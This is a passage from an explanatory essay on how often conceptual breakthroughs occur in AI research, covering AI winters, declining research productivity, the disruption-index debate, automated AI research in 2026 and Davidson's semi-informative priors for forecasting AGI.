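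The second collapse followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply many rules collected from human specialists. Companies spent heavily on them in the early 1980s, but the rules were expensive to maintain and the programs failed in situations nobody had anticipated. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

These dates match the gaps between ideas poorly. Temporal-difference learning appeared the year after the 1987 collapse, and LSTM in 1997. No comparable collapse occurred near the start of the 17-year gap after LSTM. If backpropagation is dated to 1986, the 22-year gap before convolutional networks ran from 1958 to 1980, so it started before American funding for AI became generous.

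Funding may matter less to ideas than to working systems, because an idea can take little money to develop. Backpropagation, for example, came from a student's thesis. The funding cuts were also partly a result of slow progress. Schmidhuber writes that failed predictions of human-level AI had discredited some of the field in the 1960s and 1970s. Still, fewer jobs and students in one decade could lead to fewer ideas in the next, and twelve dates are not enough evidence to rule that out.

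### Thresholds

An old idea can also seem to succeed suddenly because something else has passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years before John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. As Grace explains, faster aircraft could not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles, so years of gradual progress then showed up in the record all at once.

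Convolutional networks succeeded only after computing power and data reached a similar threshold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such ideas can be hard to recognise beforehand. At small scale, the transformer was only several times as efficient as an LSTM, and another design might look worse than its rivals until somebody trains a very large version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that model, a sudden supply of excellent ideas would not improve AI until enough computing power was available.

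Thresholds mainly explain why results are uneven, but they can also make ideas cluster. Once deep networks had worked on ImageNet, researchers had good reason to try new variations and could quickly see which ones helped. Each breakthrough of this kind makes the next more likely. All six of the extra advances in the longer list date from 2012 to 2020. That effect is a more plausible cause of the cluster than a change in funders' mood, although chance could have produced a cluster of that size.

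### Physics since the 1970s

Fundamental physics has had a longer quiet period than AI. A short list of its most successful new theories might include special relativity (1905), general relativity (1915), quantum mechanics (1925), quantum electrodynamics (1948), the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force (1967) and the theory of the strong nuclear force (1973). The average gap between them is 13.6 years. In the 53 years since 1973, experiments have confirmed no new theory of comparable importance.

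If the earlier rate in physics had continued, the chance of waiting 53 years or more would be e^(−53/13.6), or about 2 per cent. The 22-year gap in AI is much less surprising, because with an average gap of 7.2 years, the chance that at least one of eleven gaps will be that long is about 40 per cent. Physics therefore looks more uneven than AI, and its rate of breakthroughs has probably fallen.

The comparison understates progress in physics, however. Experimenters have made major discoveries since 1973, including evidence in 1998 that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Theorists have proposed many new theories, and if an experiment confirms one of them, that theory will date from the supposedly quiet period. Physicists also expect a theory to explain and predict, while several advances on the AI list are methods that work for reasons nobody fully understands.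 The AI list would be much shorter if it contained only confirmed general theories.

### Whether breakthroughs are speeding up

Some writers think breakthroughs are getting steadily closer together. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber proposed that each interval between major breakthroughs in computing is about half as long as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, between 1834 and 1840. A century after that, between 1931 and 1941, Gödel and Turing laid the foundations of computer science and Konrad Zuse built working computers. The World Wide Web followed in 1990, about half a century later.

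The next breakthrough was due around 2015, 25 years after the web. The intervals after the web, of 25, 12.5, 6.25 years and so on, add up to 50 years, so the series would end in about 2040, with breakthroughs coming infinitely fast. Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in human history as a whole, starting about 40,000 years ago with modern humans spreading across the world.

Schmidhuber also gave a good reason to doubt it. A historian in 1525 might have noticed that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began about 24 years after that. By the same reasoning, the historian would have predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people may give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. Someone who remembers one great event from the last 10 to 20 years,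 one from 20 to 40 years ago and one from 40 to 80 years ago will see intervals that shrink towards the present, even if great events have always come at the same rate.

The pattern is also hard to test, because almost any period of a few years has some candidate. Supporters could count the ImageNet result of 2012 or the transformer of 2017 as the breakthrough due in 2015. In the list of twelve AI advances, six fall in the first half of the period from 1943 to 2022 and six in the second, which shows no sign of acceleration. In the longer list the split is five to thirteen, but most of the difference comes from the six recent ideas, some of which may seem minor in fifty years.

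There is much better evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Its later estimate, from September 2026, was 14 points a year, so the pace increased once and then stayed roughly steady.

AI capabilities can improve faster without more frequent conceptual breakthroughs. The acceleration came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which relied largely on older ideas, and companies were also spending far more on computation. Scores can also rise quickly without new underlying ideas because, as Nguyen points out, AI developers can train their systems directly on the measures that others use to judge them, whereas practical and ethical limits prevent doctors from improving treatments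 this way.

Even measured progress in algorithms can continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that all had the same design but used more computation each year. Their efficiency appeared to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stayed at a factor of two. Progress in particle physics has been similar. The energy of accelerators rose without sudden jumps, according to AI Impacts, while the most successful theory of particles still dates from the 1970s.

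## More researchers, automated research and the rate of new ideas

AI's conceptual breakthroughs have come at a roughly steady rate since the 1940s, but far more people are now looking for them, so each one seems to take many more researcher-years than it used to. Economists have measured the same change in several other fields, most famously in computer chip design.

### Research productivity and Moore's law

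Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research it took to keep this going. They used the formula

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Bloom and his co-authors calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year both in the early 1970s and in 2014, but by 2014 the effective number of researchers was 18 times larger. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. They also found declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity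 in the American economy as a whole halved about every 13 years.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 21 doublings, a chip holds about two million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds two million times as many as the first did. That doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher added over 100,000 times as many transistors as one did then. Percentages make sense for economists because they want to explain percentage growth in incomes. Conceptual breakthroughs have no such natural unit, so researchers can only count them.

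### How much effort an AI breakthrough takes

Nobody has a reliable count of AI researchers over the field's whole history. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 requested funding for ten people. A study by Jurowetzki and colleagues covered 143,000 AI researchers who published between 2000 and 2021 (listed in Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*). Submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 21,575 in 2025, though part of that increase comes from researchers writing more papers each.

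The table uses guesses that roughly fit these figures. It applies them to the list of twelve AI advances and to the longer list, which adds six more recent ones.

| Period | Guess at average number of researchers | Researcher-years | Advances, short list | Researcher-years per advance, short list | Researcher-years per advance, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1975 | 300 | 6,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
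| 1976–1995 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 1996–2015 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 67,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 150,000 | 1,500,000 | 2 | 750,000 | 375,000 |

On these guesses, an advance took about 190 times as much effort in the last period as in the first, even with the longer list. If the last workforce figure is ten times too high, the increase is still about 19-fold. It's therefore fairly safe to say that effort per advance rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Most people who now publish on AI are applying known methods to new problems, and it's debatable whether they should count as looking for breakthroughs. Some ideas from the last few years will also turn out to be important, which will lower the recent figure for effort per advance. Linnainmaa, who accounts for one of the three early advances, wasn't an AI researcher.

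A claim such as "one breakthrough per decade" leaves out both the size of the workforce and the effort each breakthrough takes. Suppose a field had one breakthrough in the past ten years while its workforce grew by 10 per cent a year. If that growth continues, the field will put in 2.6 times as many researcher-years over the next decade. That should produce 2.6 breakthroughs if each takes the same effort as the last one, but only one if each takes 2.6 times as much. If the next breakthrough does take 2.6 times as much effort and the workforce stops growing, the wait will be about 16 years. A steady rate per decade can therefore result from workforce growth offsetting the rising effort per breakthrough, and it may not last if either trend changes.

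Like AI, other fields now need more effort for each advance. Fundamental physics has had many more researchers since 1973 than it had in Einstein's day, but they have produced no confirmed theory as important as those of his time.

### Crowded fields

New ideas may be harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues' title suggests, or researchers in a large field may be bad at noticing them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, of which AI was one of the ten largest. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

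The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and checked how well one year's ranking predicted the next, on a scale where 1 means the order did not change. The figure was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

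Chu and Evans suggest two causes. First, readers faced with too many papers fall back on the famous ones, and authors learn to present their work as an extension of those. Second, new ideas interfere with one another. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. Sand dropped one grain at a time can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when it falls quickly, many small slides interrupt one another.

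Their results also show a shorter recognition lag in larger fields. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent of their field, the typical one took nine years to get there in a small field and less than a year in the largest. But papers in large fields were less likely ever to reach the top. The lag may be shorter there because papers that need time to find readers never reach the top, so only the immediate successes are measured. AI's quick adoption of the transformer could partly reflect this.

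Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Fields grow as they age, and an older field may have fewer surprising discoveries left. They still found an effect of size after accounting for the passage of time, but nobody can test this by doubling the size of one field and comparing it with an identical field left unchanged.

### Measuring disruption

Chu and Evans also used a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. Its usual name is the CD index, for consolidation and disruption, and it sorts later papers into three groups: F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only the references. Then

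CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If ten later papers cite only the new paper, six cite only its references and four cite both, the score is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 means that they all cite both.

The shares in the table are Chu and Evans's estimates. Multiplying each share by the size of the field gives the number of papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Share with a score above zero | Number | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number |
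|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields produce more disruptive papers in total, but each paper is much less likely to be disruptive. A field with 100 times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that average scores had fallen steeply over six decades. The result drew wide attention and started a long argument about whether the decline was real.

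The main objection concerns missing data. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores exactly 1 once anyone cites it. If a database lost the references of the paper that scored 0.3, its score would become 14/14. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published charts, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of papers with no recorded references, 93 per cent had some. Such errors had become rarer over time, which makes older papers look more disruptive than newer ones. Without the scores of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

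Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) used their critics' own data to answer them in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They left out every paper without references and still found that the average paper fell by about 16 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. When they ran their critics' statistical model on the original data, the score fell by 0.082, slightly less than the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They added that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Curious George books, which have no references.

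*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026, and the two sides still disagree. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quotes his colleague Vincent Ginis as saying that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. But the criticism's published title, which is milder than the 2024 draft's, states that the errors "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline remains large.

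Another problem with the index is "citation inflation", the subject of work by Alexander Petersen and colleagues that The Economist describes. As more papers appear, there is more to cite, so average scores should drop even if nothing else changes. If three of the ten papers in the earlier example that cited only the new paper now add one of its references, because longer reference lists have become normal, the score drops from 0.3 to (7 − 7)/20, or zero, although the paper matters as much as before. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, weighted the index to allow for the growth in publishing, and found that it had stayed close to neutral for fifty years and risen modestly since 2000. The index also misses some obvious cases, such as AlphaFold, which does not count as disruptive even though its makers won a Nobel prize within four years.

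Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies of the question, and most reported a decline. Some of those studies compared the wording of patents or the features of cars and mobile phones instead of using citations. Together, the studies are harder to dismiss than any single result. However, Park, Leahey and Funk are co-authors of the collection, and it began with papers that cite four articles on the disruption index, two of them by members of that team.

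It is plausible that the share of disruptive papers is falling, though I would not put much weight on the size of the decline. A falling share need not mean fewer breakthroughs a year.

Li and colleagues, whose study is also in the inventory, examined 41 million papers. The share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. On those figures, science as a whole resembles the chip industry, in that a growing workforce produces a steady output.

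### Disruption and variety in AI

AI may be an exception to the general decline. According to Wu and colleagues' inventory, Tang and colleagues found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, as deep learning came to dominate the field. Cao and Cai found the opposite for AI patents, whose disruption scores fell over the past two decades in almost every branch of AI. Both could be right, since companies may patent refinements while researchers publish new methods. The rise among papers could also come partly from citation habits. In a fast-moving field, authors cite last year's method but not the older work behind it, which raises the score of last year's paper whether or not its idea was new.

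In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing. They also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who moved from universities to companies went on to produce less disruptive work.

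A narrower field can make faster progress for a while, because everyone shares the same tools and can reuse each other's results. But if the next breakthrough lies outside its focus, the field may be slower to find it. Research on neural networks survived the 1970s and 1990s because a few people kept working on them when most of the field had moved on.

### The argument that AI could slow science

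Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI could make science slower. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as it can be measured, stayed level or slowed. They think scientists' attention and understanding limit progress, not the supply of results, so tools that help people write more papers would not remove that limit.

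They give further reasons to expect harm. Scientists often use machine learning without noticing mistakes, and such mistakes had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common. A model that predicts well can also keep a wrong theory in use, because people feel less need to replace it. Scientists who let a tool do the work may never develop the understanding they need for the next idea.

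Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, uses William Farr's maps of cholera deaths in Victorian London to illustrate the danger of good predictions. Farr found that people on low ground died more often and blamed bad air collecting there, but low ground was also closer to the polluted Thames. A modern AI system trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak very well without producing the idea of a germ in the water, which nobody had recorded. Djajadikerta also cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower.

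Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about tools like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders they set out to answer were predicting what much better systems would do. That is a fair objection to their argument, but it doesn't settle the question, because better systems will produce even more for people to read. A stronger objection is that AI can also help people read and check research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more tools that find errors and reproduce results, and in mathematics, computer-checked proofs already spare readers some of the checking.

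How far the argument applies to AI research depends on how AI researchers settle disputes. They can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, and they can adopt it before they understand it, as they did with backpropagation. Attention is less of a bottleneck when an easy test can identify the good ideas. But readers still have to understand a theory of why networks work in order to judge it, so a very large number of papers could do real harm there.

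### Automated AI research in late 2026

Companies now use AI systems to do a growing part of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose what to work on. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people still had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

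Anthropic published a different measure the same month, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is not independent, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it.

The share of work led by Claude rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but in a system card from September 2026 (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, assuming tasks follow one another. Claude would have to do at least half the work instantly to double the pace this way. The actual speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps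 with work it doesn't lead, or lower because it isn't instant and people have to check what it does.

Some people hope for, and others fear, a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI. Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a system takes 12 months to double its own efficiency, and can then do twice as much research in the same time. The next doubling will be faster if it needs less than twice as much research, and slower if it needs more. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes nine months and the one after that takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months.

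Chip designers were well below that point. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over 21 doublings, or only about 15 per cent more researchers per doubling. If AI research got harder at the same rate, and research effort doubled each time efficiency did, the loop would speed up quickly. But AI research also needs experiments, and a more efficient researcher, human or not, still has to wait for computers to run them.

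### Faster work and new concepts

None of these measures counts conceptual breakthroughs. A system can write code, run experiments and tune settings much faster than a person without having an idea that changes what others build on. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

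Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have their own answer to a question may judge someone else's harshly. But these people also knew the questions best. The result fits the companies' own descriptions of systems carrying out research that people have chosen and defined.

*The Industrialization of Research* argues that this limit may be deep. It proposes giving an AI system everything physicists knew by 1905 to test whether it comes up with special relativity. It argues that language models recombine what they have learned, and that this would not have been enough. It concludes that automated research would probably produce many small results and fewer great ones.

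This may be right about relativity, but most breakthroughs in AI have required less originality. The transformer was largely a combination of recent methods, and OpenAI's unit distance counterexample applied known tools to a new problem. A system that can only recombine existing ideas could still produce ideas like these.

Choosing among those ideas may be harder than producing them. Djajadikerta points out that automated systems tend to judge a proposal by how well it agrees with existing work, which counts against really new ideas. In AI research, a system can run an experiment instead, but usually a small one to save money. A small experiment would have missed most of the transformer's advantage, so automated researchers that test thousands of ideas in this way could reject the next design like it.

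Researcher-years will also become harder to count, because a thousand copies of one model share far more of their training, tastes and mistakes than a thousand people do. Running more copies, as in GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at the same Erdős problems, adds a lot of labour but much less variety, so it should speed up testing ideas more than discovering unusual ones.

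## Estimating the next breakthrough from past rates

The simplest way to forecast a breakthrough is to assume that similar things will keep happening at their past rate. This requires a count of past successes and failures, but little knowledge of AI. Many forecasters, however, care most about AI that can match people at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built yet under demanding definitions. They therefore need a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

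### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave such a rule, using the sunrise as his example. Suppose someone has seen the sun rise on each of N days and knows nothing else about it. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 4/5 after three days. Dividing sunrises by days would make the next sunrise certain even after three days, which is far too confident. Laplace's formula gives the same result as adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary day without a sunrise to the count before dividing.

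For human-level AI, each year without it counts as a failure. If the count starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, there were 70 failures by the end of 2025. Adding the two imaginary observations gives a chance of 1/72 for 2026. If 2026 fails too, the chance for 2027 is 1/73. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of success within ten years is therefore about 12 per cent.

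Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for the early years of AI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length chosen for each trial, falling to 83 per cent with two-year trials and rising to 99 per cent with one-month trials.

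The rule goes wrong because it counts only past failures as a reason to doubt that success is near. Davidson gives the example of someone who guesses that a new building will stand for about another month because it has stood for a month so far. Most buildings last much longer than that. Similarly, most ambitious research projects take longer than a year, so there was good reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI even before anyone had tried and failed to build it.

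### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A "prior" is a probability that someone holds before looking at further evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because they use common sense about difficult research but ignore how AI systems work. They have four inputs:

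- the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt;
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate;
- the start date;
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. Davidson preferred an f of about 1/300. With v = 1, that is like having seen one success and 299 failures before 1956. After 70 real failures, the yearly chance of success is 1/370, and the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6 per cent.

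| First-trial probability | Median wait expected in 1956 | Chance in 2026 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

The table shows that 70 years of failure should lower an optimistic starting estimate much more than a pessimistic one. Someone who began with Laplace's rule has to cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, while someone who began at 1/1,000 has little reason to change it, because they expected those 70 failures. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast has to come mainly from an initial belief that the problem is extremely hard. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a clear introduction to the method, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability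 as 4 per cent. That figure is roughly his result for 2036 with f = 1/300, and using 4 per cent as f would raise the result to about 15 per cent.

The number of virtual successes, v, matters less, as long as it isn't extreme. If f is 1/100 and v is 1, then 100 failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/200. If v is 10, they reduce it only to 1/110. If v is 0.1, they reduce it to 1/1,100, which seems too large a drop for a wait that was never very surprising. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

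When f is 1/300, the start date makes little difference either. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. The start could arguably be as early as 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate their work since then. Few people were inventing anything in ancient times, so those years should count for less. Weighting them in proportion to population or economic growth gives a chance of about 3 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if every year counts equally.

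### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson estimated f from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might be similar enough to supply a rate.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How much Davidson thought it told him |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
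| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Some |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | A little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious estimate allows for them and gives AGI a 25 per cent chance within 100 years of effort. The class of transformative inventions sets an upper limit, because AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative invention of any kind. He used the technologies of 2020 to check the method, which would be flawed if it implied that several of them would arrive within a decade.

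The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. Davidson considered these the best data of the four but doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

Because calendar years don't reflect the growth of AI's workforce, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000.

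He took this definition from a standard economic model of research, in which

yearly progress = δ × researchers × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is less than 1, as the economic evidence suggests, A is proportional to total research effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1 per cent increase in total effort then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, about 2 per cent if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumed that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

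Total American research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson treated this as the normal pace, at which counting years and counting effort give the same forecast. For AI he assumed growth of 11 per cent, based on the number of published papers. At that pace each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as normal, so the past 70 years count as about 174 failures and the next ten as 25 further attempts. With f = 1/300 for a normal year, this raises the ten-year chance from 2.6 to 5.0 per cent, which is less than a 2.5-fold increase because the extra failures partly offset the extra attempts.

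This forecast also depends on the workforce continuing to grow. If growth stopped, the same number of researchers would add 11 per cent to the total in the first year but only about 5 per cent after ten years, so by then there would be fewer than half as many trials a year.

Davidson's other definition of a trial was a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. It gave the highest forecasts because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. He also gave half the weight in this estimate to late start dates, which exclude most past failures.

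| Trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson began with 30 per cent confidence in each definition and 10 per cent in AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI not arriving by 2020. If one version had put that probability at 50 per cent and another at 25 per cent, the first version's weight would double relative to the second's. This produced an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 per cent).

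### When breakthroughs have happened before

Conceptual breakthroughs have happened many times in AI, so they need a different formula from AGI. If a field has had k breakthroughs in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next m years is

1 − (T/(T + m))^k

The formula assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random and at a steady rate. Since nobody knows that rate, it averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. It starts by treating a rate between one and ten per century as equally likely as one between ten and a hundred. It can't be used for AGI, because it gives a probability of zero when k = 0. After a very long run of failures, Davidson's method gives almost the same formula, with v in place of k.

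The table applies the formula to the 70 years from 1956 to 2025 and the ten years after that. The counts are invented to show how the method behaves, so the results are not forecasts.

| Breakthroughs in 70 years | Chance of at least one in the next ten | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 3% |
| 7 | 61% | 9% |
| 14 | 85% | 32% |

A person who counts only changes as large as the move from hand-written rules to learning from data might find four breakthroughs, while someone who also counts widely used techniques could easily find 14. They could agree about every event in AI's history and still disagree about whether another breakthrough is likely within a decade. The dated list of AI's advances has ten since 1956, or 16 with the recent additions, which would put the chance of another within a decade at 74 or 88 per cent. The statistical details matter much less: assuming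 that the rate is exactly seven in 70 years, instead of averaging over possible rates, changes the estimated chance from 61 to 63 per cent.

The last column matters to people who think AGI needs several more breakthroughs. Its figures differ by a factor of ten, but a stricter definition of a breakthrough should also reduce the number still needed, because each one is larger. A forecaster who uses a loose definition for past breakthroughs and a strict one for those still needed will predict AGI too soon.

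The next breakthrough may not be the kind a forecaster is waiting for. If there have been seven breakthroughs in 70 years, the chance of at least one more within ten years is about 61 per cent. If only one in ten is of the right kind, the chance of getting one of those within ten years is about 9 per cent.

The shorter dated list allows a rough check of the formula against history. By the end of 1997 the list had seven advances in 42 years, which implies a 78 per cent chance of another within ten years, but none came. By the end of 2013 the chance had dropped to 67 per cent, and three came in the next ten years. Two cases are too few to show whether the percentages are right. The check also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1997 could not have known that long short-term memory, published that year, would belong on the list.

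Estimates of the rate of breakthroughs are less certain when there are fewer breakthroughs to count. The typical error is about 1/√k of the estimated rate, where k is the number of breakthroughs, or 50 per cent with four and 27 per cent with 14. A strict definition therefore selects the most important breakthroughs but leaves the least data for estimating their rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), like the 2025 edition, describes technical breakthroughs as unpredictable. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly have levelled off near present capabilities or accelerated dramatically. Estimates of the chance of another breakthrough do little to narrow that range, since they run from 41 to 85 per cent depending on the definition.

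### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and those classes can have different rates. An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old who smokes and cycles to work will live might get one answer from records of smokers and another from records of cyclists. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. The insurer can at least look for records of people who both smoke and cycle, but there are no records of past attempts at AGI by other civilisations.

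Davidson's choice of classes favours projects that scientists take seriously. Reviewers of his report suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. They also suggested using the time between first imagining a technology and achieving it, which for flight ran from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. A forecaster who relied on these classes would choose a much lower f.

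Davidson uses several reference classes and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. He would treat alchemy differently from AGI because most experts in the field think AGI is possible, and because human brains show that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons, but they are judgements about AI, and past rates were meant to minimise reliance on such judgements. Using several classes shows the range of answers but not which one is right.

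### Whether there was ever a first trial

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that no clear-cut event in 1956 was the first attempt at AGI, so it makes no sense to give such an attempt a probability or relate it to later ones. The commenter calls the resulting prior "useless".

The formula doesn't need a literal first trial. A forecaster can estimate the chance of success within the first 100 years of effort, then find the f that gives this chance. If the trials are months instead of years, f becomes smaller and the forecast stays almost the same. This answers the complaint about the phrase "first trial", but the forecaster still has to decide whether the chance within 100 years should be 25 per cent or 5, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

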